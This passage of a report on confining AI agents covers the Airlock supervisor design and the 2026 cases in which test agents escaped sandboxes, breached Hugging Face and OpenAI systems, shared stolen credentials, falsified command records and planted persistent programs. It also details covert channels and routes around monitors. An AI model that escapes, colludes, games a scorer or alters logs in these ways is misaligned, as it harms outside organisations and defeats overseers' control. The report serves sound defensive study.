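In their own work, the developers found six cases like the unenforced limit mentioned earlier, including one in the assumptions of a mathematical result. Normal runs stay below the limits, so they do not reveal these defects.

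A developer can find untested limits by deleting the code that enforces them and checking whether any test fails. *Bounded Loops* describes a limit on repairs that depends on three rules. When the developers listed these rules, they found that only one had a test. They wrote tests for the other two and confirmed that the new tests failed when the rules were deleted.

One deletion made a test fail in the ordinary way. The other removed the code that counts repairs by reading a permanent log. The count was then held in memory, so each restart reset it to zero and the test never ended. The same fault in a payment system would give an agent a new budget after every crash.

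A limit can also fail because the software checks it too rarely. If a program checks its time limit only between attempts, one long attempt can run far past it. *Bounded Loops* therefore stops an agent during an attempt and reserves part of the time for a written handover. It lets the final check of the work finish after time runs out, so a run can exceed its limit by the length of that check.

Deleting code reveals a missing safeguard only if some test exercises that safeguard. If the budget check were removed from APEX, the overspending scenario would immediately show 15 accepted purchases instead of ten. If the check and the recording were separate steps, the same scenarios would not reveal the flaw, because none of them sends two payments together. Ghosh's ten attacks with a changing fee exist only because an auditor had already found the payment error.

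Tests also become less informative once developers have used them to make repairs. *Bounded Loops* examines the checks that decide whether an agent has finished a task. After the developers repaired those checks, none of 209 deliberately damaged results passed. They then damaged results in new ways without changing the checks, and 23.3% of these passed.

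## Airlock: limits that hold after the agent's operating system is compromised

A budget that passes every test can still fail if the agent takes over the machine that enforces it. Most sandboxes rely on the host's software to separate the agent from its supervisor, the program that checks the agent's requests, holds its credentials and writes its logs. If both run on the same kernel, an agent that takes over the kernel also controls the supervisor. AEGIS assumes this does not happen.

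In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) assume instead that the attacker already controls the agent's kernel and that the host may be helping the attacker. Their design responds to recent incidents in which agents escaped their sandboxes. They argue that giving the agent an ordinary virtual machine with its own kernel is not enough, because agents have escaped from virtual machines too.

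Omega is also designed for an untrusted host, but it runs its agents and checks in one confidential virtual machine and separates them by privilege level. Airlock runs the agent and the supervisor in separate confidential machines.

### OpenShell, the runtime that Airlock adapts

Abdollahi and colleagues built Airlock around OpenShell, an open-source program from NVIDIA for running agents under restrictions. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes four parts:

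- **The sandbox** runs the agent and restricts the files and networks it can reach, including from any program it starts.
- **The supervisor** checks outbound requests against a policy. It can allow an agent to read from a service but refuse to let it write there.
- **The gateway** manages the sandboxes and their policies.
- **The policy prover** uses formal logic to check whether a policy stays within boundaries the operator has set. If it does not, the prover identifies an action that would cross them.

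The restrictions inside the sandbox depend on the Linux kernel. According to NVIDIA, Landlock limits file access, and seccomp, which filters system calls, blocks attempts to gain more privileges. OpenShell locks both when it creates the sandbox, but an operator can change the network rules while the agent runs.

NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* places a supervisor inside every sandbox workload, but by October 2026 NVIDIA (2026) described the supervisor as completely separate from the sandbox. In the default arrangement that Abdollahi and colleagues used for comparison, the supervisor and sandbox run in separate containers on one machine. The containers share a kernel, so they stay separate only while that kernel is intact.

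Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that NVIDIA tested OpenShell's handling of permissions in 12 sessions, totalling nine hours, in which agents tried to gain write access to a protected code repository. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. This is some evidence that a fixed check can catch a model's mistake, but it doesn't show whether OpenShell would withstand an agent that attacks the kernel.

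### Two machines and two devices

Airlock uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), a set of processor features for confidential virtual machines. The host allocates memory and processor time to these machines, but the processor prevents the host from reading or changing their private memory. A small piece of trusted firmware, the Realm Management Monitor, controls which memory each machine can access.

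One confidential machine contains the agent, its tools and its sub-agents. The other contains OpenShell's supervisor and gateway. Each has its own Linux kernel.

A virtual machine normally reaches the network and the disk through software on the host. In Airlock, the supervisor's machine provides this access instead. The agent's machine has only two external devices, one for network traffic and one for files, and both connect to the supervisor's machine. The two machines exchange data through a region of memory that only they can reach, which was 32 MB in the tests.

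The firmware sets up this arrangement as follows:

1. Each machine submits a policy that identifies the other by a measurement of its initial state, such as its kernel and start-up settings.
2. The firmware checks that the two policies agree and that the measurements match its own.
3. It opens the shared region to these two machines alone. It also removes any memory that the agent's machine shares with the host and prevents new sharing.
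4. It adds the accepted policy to the attestation evidence. Neither machine can change the policy afterwards.

The resulting attestation covers the supervisor's software, the identity of the agent's machine and the restrictions on its memory. It lets an outsider check which limits apply to the agent. Abdollahi and colleagues give the example of a booking website verifying that a request comes from an agent confined under a known policy.

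A program in the supervisor's machine checks each file request against a list of permitted paths. Landlock applies the same list inside the sandbox. An attacker who controls the agent's kernel can switch Landlock off, but the supervisor's check continues to work.

That check's apparent weakness is that its rules depend on which user account made the request, and the agent's kernel supplies that information. A hijacked kernel could label the agent's request as coming from the administrator's account, which may have the wider access needed to start the machine. An operator should therefore assume that a hijacked kernel can reach any file that any account on the agent's machine is allowed to use.

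### Placeholder credentials

The operator gives the real credentials to the gateway, and they stay in the supervisor's machine. The agent receives fake ones. When the agent sends a request that the policy approves for a particular service, the supervisor replaces the fake credential with the real one.

This would have prevented the leak in the *INFUSE* run described at the start, provided the operator had kept the real key out of the agent's files. The agent would have copied a worthless placeholder into the repository.

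A real credential can still leak, because some services repeat parts of a request in their reply and a redirect can send a request to an unintended address. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest credentials that work only for one client, or public-key credentials, which prove possession of a key without sending it.

Keeping a key secret also does not prevent its misuse. A hijacked agent can make any number of approved requests, and the supervisor will attach the real key to each one. Secrecy still helps because the attacker cannot take the key and use it elsewhere after the operator stops the agent.

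### One HTTPS request from start to finish

Suppose the agent wants to send a prompt to its model provider over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol of the web.

1. The agent tries to open a connection. A small program in the sandbox, the broker, intercepts the call and forwards it through the network device.
2. The supervisor compares the destination and the type of request with the network policy, and refuses the connection if they do not match.
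3. If they do match, a logging program in the supervisor's machine records the new connection. The records form a hash chain, like the entries in LoopHarness's memory log.
4. The logging program sends the record to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones. The service returns a signed receipt.
5. Only then does the supervisor's machine open the connection, through its own network card.
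6. The supervisor inserts the real credential and passes data between the agent and the provider.

An attacker who controls the agent's kernel can bypass the broker and write messages directly to the network device. This gives the attacker no advantage, because the same supervisor receives the messages and applies the same checks.

The connection waits for the receipt because nobody can undo a connection once it has left the device. The wait averaged 259 milliseconds in the tests, most of it the ledger service's response time. The rule also means that an outage of that service would presumably stop the agent from opening any new HTTPS connection.

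File requests go ahead without waiting for their records to reach the ledger. The logging program groups these records and sends them every two seconds by default. Unencrypted web requests and queries to the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses, also leave before their records reach the ledger. When nothing happens, the program still writes a record every ten seconds, so an investigator can tell an idle agent from a log that has stopped.

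The network records contain details such as the destination, but not the content of the messages, so an investigator could learn that the agent contacted its model provider but not that its prompts contained patient records. The waiting rule applies only when a connection opens, so a program can send many requests over one open connection without waiting again.

### What survives each compromise

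Airlock's guarantees depend on how far the attacker gets:

| Protection | Attacker controls the agent's machine | Attacker also controls the supervisor's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Network and file rules | Still in force | Lost |
| Real credentials | Usable for approved requests, but not readable | Readable |
| Earlier log records | Intact | Intact if already in the external ledger |
| New log records | Reliable | Unreliable |

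After the supervisor's machine is compromised, the external ledger is the only protection left. The attacker can add false entries but cannot rewrite old ones. Some records from the last few seconds may be missing, but only those of file accesses, unencrypted web requests and DNS queries.

The external copy can also be incomplete, because each ledger entry holds at most 8 KiB. If the agent produces more records than fit, the entry contains a hash that covers all of them but the full text of only some. An attacker could create many files just before opening a connection, then take over the supervisor's machine and delete the local records. The ledger would show that records were missing, but perhaps not where the connection went.

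An agent might also escape to the host and find a network connection there that bypasses the supervisor. The network policy would then not apply to its messages, but the agent would not have the real credentials.

Everything else in Airlock depends on keeping the attacker out of the supervisor's machine. Airlock adds or changes about 12,600 lines of code, but its trusted computing base also includes the processor, the firmware, OpenShell's supervisor and a complete Linux kernel. This base is far too large for the complete analysis Anderson wanted. But the agent cannot make system calls to the supervisor's kernel and can reach it only through the two devices.

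Those devices process data that the attacker writes. The agent's machine also supplies the description of the shared memory's layout, which the supervisor's machine uses to find the messages. A mistake in checking that description could let the attacker into the supervisor's machine. By default, the supervisor's kernel handles the network device's messages directly, because this was faster than using an ordinary program. A flaw in that part of the kernel would be especially dangerous. An operator more worried about attacks than speed could choose the ordinary program instead.

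Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that a future version could move the checks to a data processing unit, a network device with its own processor. NVIDIA promotes a similar approach in Sentry, which monitors agents from such a device. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), one of NVIDIA's designs places the device between the agent and its model, and Sentry can stop an agent that tries to cross its software boundary. Biometric Update reports that NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. That would make the containment time c very short, but the detection delay T would still depend on Sentry detecting the problem.

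### Harm through permitted routes

Airlock is not designed to prevent an agent from misusing services that the policy allows. For example, an agent that may write to a code-hosting site can publish private files there. The supervisor can distinguish reading from writing, but even a read request can carry stolen data in the requested address.

Like AEGIS, Airlock depends on the operator choosing the right policy. OpenShell's policy prover does not remove that dependence, because somebody still has to set the boundaries it checks against.

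Airlock also does not protect against denial of service. The host controls the processor time of both machines, so a malicious host can stop the agent or its supervisor at any moment. The design does not cover physical attacks on the hardware either.

Some covert channels remain between the agent's machine and the host. The agent's machine still contacts the host when it reads or writes certain device settings. If the attacker controls both sides, the agent can encode data in those values or in the timing of the reads and writes. Shared hardware also creates channels, because one program's activity can affect another's speed. Even a slow channel could carry a short secret from a document the agent has read. The real credentials could leak this way only if a service sent them back to the agent's machine, because they don't otherwise enter it.

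### Adding a budget

Airlock limits where the agent can act, but not how much it can do there. The test machine's network card runs at 2.5 gigabits per second, so a hijacked agent could send nearly 19 GB a minute to an approved destination.

All the agent's permitted network traffic passes through the supervisor, so it would be a good place for the kind of inline budget that AEGIS lacks. The budget would hold even if an attacker controlled the agent's kernel, unlike ContractWarden's inline checks, which run in that kernel.

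The counter would also need protection. CCA protects a running machine's memory but not its disk, so a malicious host could renew the budget by restoring an old copy of the disk from when the agent had spent less. The operator could keep the counter in the external ledger or use storage that detects old copies. Abdollahi and colleagues tried one such storage system, ShieldFS, with Airlock, but did not build a budget.

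A budget in money would require more work because the supervisor would have to read the amount in each payment request. For some transactions, such as options trades, it would also have to calculate the largest possible loss.

### Which claims the experiments tested

No commercial processor with CCA was available, so Abdollahi and colleagues checked that Airlock worked in QEMU, a program that emulates the missing processor features. They measured Airlock's speed on a small development board that imitates the protected machines in software.

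These experiments show that the two machines can communicate, that OpenShell runs across them, and that the policy checks and logging work. Abdollahi and colleagues support the main security claims by argument, explaining why a hijacked kernel could not open another route, read the real credentials or alter the log, provided that the hardware, firmware and supervisor behave correctly. They report neither attack tests on the prototype nor a formal proof of the complete design.

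The argument about the network is fairly convincing because it does not depend on any software in the agent's machine. It is much less certain that the supervisor's machine can safely handle hostile messages, which depends on details of the code. Testers could examine this without the new hardware by taking control of the agent's kernel in the emulator and sending malformed messages, misleading file paths and false account names. Testing whether the hardware keeps the host out requires real processors, because the development board lacks the necessary memory checks.

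### Speed on the development board

The speed measurements compare Airlock with simpler arrangements on the same board. The baseline for signals is two confidential machines that notify each other through the host, and for messages and agent tasks it is a single machine containing both the agent and the supervisor.

| Measurement | Comparison | Airlock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal and reply, median | 38.5 microseconds | 9.9 microseconds | −74% |
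| 64-byte message and reply, median | 35.3 microseconds | 30.9 microseconds | −12% |
| 256 KB message and reply, median | 171.8 microseconds | 374.5 microseconds | +118% |
| Agent task, mean | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds | +7% |
| Agent task with external log, mean | 85.7 seconds | 95.0 seconds | +11% |

Signals are faster because the firmware delivers them directly. This helps with short messages, but throughput between agent and supervisor fell by 51% to 70%, so large transfers take longer. Throughput still reached at least 4.1 gigabits per second, more than the board's network card can carry, so the slowdown matters little for ordinary internet traffic.

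Most file operations lost no more than 14% of their speed. The exception was a program that waits for each small write to reach the disk. Its throughput fell by 35%, and the median wait rose to 2.5 times the original.

OpenClaw carried out 12 tasks from a public benchmark six times in each arrangement, using an outside model. Time spent on the local machine rose by 33%, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds per task. Total time rose by only 7% because the agent spent more than 70% of its time waiting for the model.

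That 7% is a rough estimate, since the number of steps the agent took varied between runs. On disk-heavy tasks, Airlock appeared 4% faster, but the agent took fewer steps in those runs. Local time per step, which allows for this difference, rose by 28%. The experimenters did not check whether the agent's answers were correct.

The external log added an average of 3.8 seconds of waiting per task, because a typical task opened about 15 new HTTPS connections. Logging file requests added less than a tenth of a second. A program that keeps its connections open would wait less often, but the log would contain fewer records of its activity.

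Protecting the disk reduced performance much more. With ShieldFS, the speed of large reads fell from 112 to 14 MB per second even without Airlock. The board has no encryption hardware and had to encrypt and decrypt in software, so Abdollahi and colleagues expect a far smaller slowdown on current Arm processors.

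## Agents that reached real systems in 2026

Airlock's design assumes that an agent may attack the machinery that confines it. In 2026, agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their tests and into other organisations' systems. The investigations that followed show how long detection took in real operations rather than in attacks staged by researchers.

The cases show how long harmful actions can go unnoticed, who notices them and what limits the harm. They do not measure resistance to prompt injection, because the agents acted during tests, training or company use.

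| Case | Date | Time unnoticed | Who noticed | Limits in force | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Under 3 days until Hugging Face cut access; 9 days until OpenAI linked it to its agents | Hugging Face | Sandboxes without direct internet access; cyber classifiers off | Code run on 41 production workers; credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories taken |
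| Medicare portal, Australia | June 18 | 44 to 74 days until OpenAI knew | Unknown | Unknown | Unauthorised access; further harm unknown |
| Anthropic's evaluations | From April | Unknown; disclosed July 30 | Unknown | Unknown | Three organisations breached; a package ran on 15 systems |
| UK AI Security Institute | Reported in August | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs; outside harm unknown |
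| OpenAI training run | September 20 | Under 15 minutes | OpenAI's monitor | Network isolation with a configuration error | Contact with an outside chatbot |

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be persistent. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

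OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) traces the attack partly to tasks that may have no solution. Agents that could not solve their task looked for another way to pass. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

The agents could discuss tasks because their sandboxes shared an internal service for downloading software packages, which they turned into a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so even a small minority of them was enough for a large attack.

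Accounts of the motive differ. Fortune (2026) describes agents searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, and OpenAI also describes a search for solutions. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the hidden strings, but believed the scorer would reject a string obtained by the wrong method. METR also found that some agents recognised the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

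In under 13 hours on Hugging Face's production systems, the agents went from running code in one worker process to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. Someone checking the logs once a day could have missed the whole escalation.

### Warnings that did not stop the runs

According to OpenAI, its staff had seen signs of trouble three times before the attack.

| Date | What staff or monitors noticed | Response |
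|---|---|---|
| May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | None reported |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged scanning of the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had administrator control of the package service | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about |

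Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice some signs and to act on others. The clearest example is the June alert, which the monitor raised and a person investigated, but the run continued. If someone judges an alert unimportant, the detection delay T continues.

The July response failed for a different reason. OpenAI rebuilt its package service to block the known routes to the internet, but left the service's own connection to the outside in place. It brought the rebuilt service online on July 6 and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7. Agents' first attempts to reach the internet through the service failed, but they succeeded by another route early on July 8. The leaders in charge of the response also did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although another team had seen it in May.

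Hugging Face was the first to recognise the attack on its systems. Dubach, a blogger who summarised the company's account, says it cut the agents' access on July 13. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

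OpenAI's next alert, on July 19, concerned activity inside OpenAI. It came more than eight days after the company's agents had first extracted information from Hugging Face's production systems. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials, which connected the two investigations. Without Hugging Face's own detection, OpenAI would have had the stolen credentials but less evidence of what the agents had done with them.

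### Five and a half hours after the alert

The events of July 19 also provide a record of how long containment took, which the AEGIS experiments lack. All times are in Coordinated Universal Time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets store |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a host machine |
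| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 00:55 on July 20 | Responders delete that administrator account |

Responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. That period includes the part of T they spent working out what the alert meant, and part of the containment time c. At the earlier example's rate of 20 MB per second, an agent could send about 400 GB in that time, but the more serious loss here was the 956 secrets.

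Those secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. OpenAI does not report that the agents used them, but an attacker who had them might be able to interfere with the monitor. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that recovery plans can have the same weakness. A plan can pass a test and still depend on credentials whose compromise would also destroy the recovery path.

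On July 19, agents in a separate run, using a different model, found key material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. An operator who only ends the current run can therefore leave behind access that the next run can use.

### Credentials and routes determined the reach

None of the agents had direct internet access, but they could all reach the package service, which could reach the internet. The network limit covered the sandbox but not this indirect route, so it failed Anderson's requirement that the check always be invoked.

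The next step required credentials, and one agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. It posted them on the message board, where any agent that read the board could use them. As with the budgets for sub-agents, a separate limit on each agent would not have bounded the total harm, because one agent's discovery gave all the others more access.

Two agents ran code on Hugging Face's production workers, and the scope of their credentials affected how far each one got. One, using GPT-5.6 Sol, obtained temporary credentials for a single machine. It could read information about that machine and its own workload, but Hugging Face's access controls blocked its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. The other, using the internal research model, obtained a credential that let it read one important secret. It used that secret to list about 54 further destinations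 and gain administrator-equivalent read access to a cluster.

The models differed, and the more persistent one may have tried harder, so this is not a controlled experiment. Still, persistence alone does not get a refused request through; the agent has to find another credential or a flaw in the check. The comparison suggests that narrow credentials limit damage even when nobody has noticed the compromise.

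Credentials obtained later gave the agents access to Hugging Face's private network, code repositories, cloud storage and internal messaging system. The agents also downloaded a private 731 MB benchmark file from a user's account. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later updated its description of the incident to say that the agents had also made limited use of four accounts on other outside services.

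Several things kept the agents from doing all the harm their access allowed. Hugging Face cut them off and replaced credentials, so copies stored elsewhere stopped working. Many of the agents' runs had also ended early on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish. The agents' goal probably mattered too. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An attacker with the same access and a destructive aim could have deleted data or altered code that customers use.

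Attestation would have done little to stop the main attack, since the models were the ones OpenAI had chosen to test. It could have helped with one side effect, which was that agents replaced a trusted container image in OpenAI's internal store with their own version under the same name. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the replacement, but it describes nothing that would have prevented this. Comparing the image's hash with an approved value would have revealed the change before the image was used.

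### How reliable the records are

The agents also tried to falsify the evidence. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained places where the recorded command was not the one that ran, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but none affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Both statements can be true, because an unaltered log can still be misleading if the recorded command conceals what ran.

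A kernel trace should do better, but on July 9 two agents gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, so a trace collected there might not have been reliable. Airlock's separate supervisor is one proposed remedy.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says that no undisclosed redaction was important to its conclusions. The investigation's scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's systems and any check of OpenAI's own technical account. The dates of the missed warnings and the July 19 timeline therefore come from OpenAI and have not been independently confirmed, though they are probably reliable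 in outline because they reflect badly on the company.

### Medicare, Anthropic and the British tests

An OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on June 18. OpenAI knew about it in August and told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the access and at least ten days after OpenAI knew. Even when a developer detects its agent's actions quickly, slow reporting leaves the system's owner exposed, because only the owner can search the system's logs, replace its credentials or warn the people affected.

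Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its agents had breached three organisations during evaluations dating back to April. A package from one of these evaluations ran on 15 systems. Software that has reached other people's machines can keep running after the developer stops the agent, so the containment time c has to include the time needed to find and remove every copy. Up to four months may have passed between the first breach and the disclosure, though Anthropic may have noticed the breach much earlier.

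The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported the only clear rate among these cases. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%) in its August results. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 4.5% and 14%, if the runs were independent. An operator cannot apply that figure to another agent or task, but it shows why a single clean test is weak evidence, since an agent that takes unsanctioned actions in 8% of runs would still pass a single run 92% of the time.

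More cases may exist. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports a lawsuit in which California alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents at OpenAI showing a "loss of control". The alleged incidents may vary greatly in severity. The published delays probably also understate the problem, because they cover only compromises that somebody eventually found.

### Earlier detection

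OpenAI first responded by blocking ExploitGym on July 20 and ending all training and use of the internal research model on July 25. In August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and OpenAI had found that some of its training runs had rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways.

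OpenAI then expanded its monitoring. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the system OpenAI published in October. Simple classifiers first screen the model's internal activity. A second model reviews the agent's reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent examines anything suspicious in more detail. The most advanced training runs skip the first stage.

To test the system, OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That is much faster than a delay of many days, but the length of the delay depends on which event counts as the start. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first connected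 to the outside on July 8, about three days before the breach. If the alert came roughly 30 hours before the breach, the agents had already had some internet access for almost two days.

A replay is also an easy test, because the developers knew what the attack looked like when they built the monitor, and it cannot show how responders would have reacted. In June, they saw an alert and let the run continue. OpenAI has since changed its rules, and on-call teams are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

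The incident of September 20 is better evidence because it was unscripted. A model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. Business Today reports that the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. A long turn could delay an alert, however, because the reviewing model examines these runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

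OpenAI has also tested a monitor for agents that its employees use on long tasks. In a replay of a small set of earlier cases, it caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor. The monitor can pause a session, but a human still makes the decision, as in June, because the user may resume the session after deciding that the alarm was false.

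### Faster shutdown

In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can stop research jobs. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each job has an identifier, and the system that runs the models checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After a stop instruction, the model can produce output for at most 35 more seconds. If Control Room fails, the models refuse all requests from research jobs.

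This addresses the containment time, and the check is outside the code of individual experiments, which researchers change often. But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or system gives the instruction to stop. Suppose an alert takes 15 minutes, and a person starts reviewing it three minutes later and takes the full 30 minutes to decide. The model stops after about 48 minutes and 35 seconds, which is long enough to send 58 GB at 20 MB per second. OpenAI wants to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but in this example that would shorten the exposure by only about 1%.

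Automatic stopping would reduce the exposure much more. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the monitor can send the stop instruction itself. With the same 15-minute alert, the exposure would be about 15 minutes and 35 seconds, or 19 GB. However, a false alarm would interrupt a training run before anyone had checked the alarm.

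Control Room stops a model's output, but not everything the model has already started. In July, the agents left a program on Hugging Face's machines that fetched new commands every five seconds, and they stored stolen keys on an outside service. Cutting off the models would have stopped new commands but left the program and the keys in place. OpenAI would still have needed to revoke credentials and ask other companies to clean their systems.

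### Fewer routes out

After the September incident, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The Insider reports that training resumed on October 1 with the models disconnected from the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes three barriers around training: restricted sandboxes, virtual machines, and network boundaries that isolate the whole cluster. It also says the July attack showed why sandboxing alone is not enough.

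Removing the route is in principle the strongest of these changes, because it lowers the damage formula's r, the rate of harm to outside systems, to zero for as long as the barriers hold, however slow the monitor is. It is uncertain whether they will hold. OpenAI had its own strongest models attack the new environment, and *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks among the findings. It is better for OpenAI to find such gaps itself, but careful rebuilding had not removed them all before the test.

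The offline rule applies to training. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains that when OpenAI's employees start to use a model, it may gain access to the internet and to the company's messages, code and internal systems. OpenAI then relies more on the model's training, on monitoring and on other system controls. The agent can therefore reach more systems when the company relies less on isolation, so the scope of the agent's credentials matters more.

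OpenAI argues that its normal product safeguards would have reduced the risk in July. In an evaluation built after the attack, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. The same reduction would have cut the 700 participants to about seven. But even a few agents might have done considerable harm, since the credentials on the message board came from a single agent's search.

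### Safety cases and outside checks

Stronger barriers are of little use if researchers can start a risky run without them. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. The aviation and nuclear power industries use safety cases, but OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" for AI because behaviour is hard to predict at each new level of capability.

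According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines would require developers to attack their own sandboxes and shared services, remove training tasks that reward cheating, and keep transcripts in storage that nobody can alter. A live monitor would also have to alert a person and automatically pause the run before it causes harm. These measures closely match the failures in July. However, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company.

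By November, OpenAI had made part of this enforceable. Raj reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. A check can confirm that the case was approved, but the protection depends on whether its argument is sound. An approved case for ExploitGym in June might have relied on the sandbox having no direct internet access, which was true but did not prevent the attack.

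Outside evaluators may help test such arguments. ITPro reports that OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal models and systems. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. That could provide the independent check of OpenAI's monitoring that the July investigation lacked.

Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the company said it made the decision independently of any safety incidents. The delay is therefore not evidence of how Anthropic responded to the breaches in its own evaluations.

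InfoCom also reports a proposal from OpenAI's leaders for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. To pass the first limit, a developer would mainly have to show that it can still monitor its models, because OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. If OpenAI is right about monitoring, detection delays could grow again as models improve, and operators would have to rely more on narrow credentials and closed network routes.
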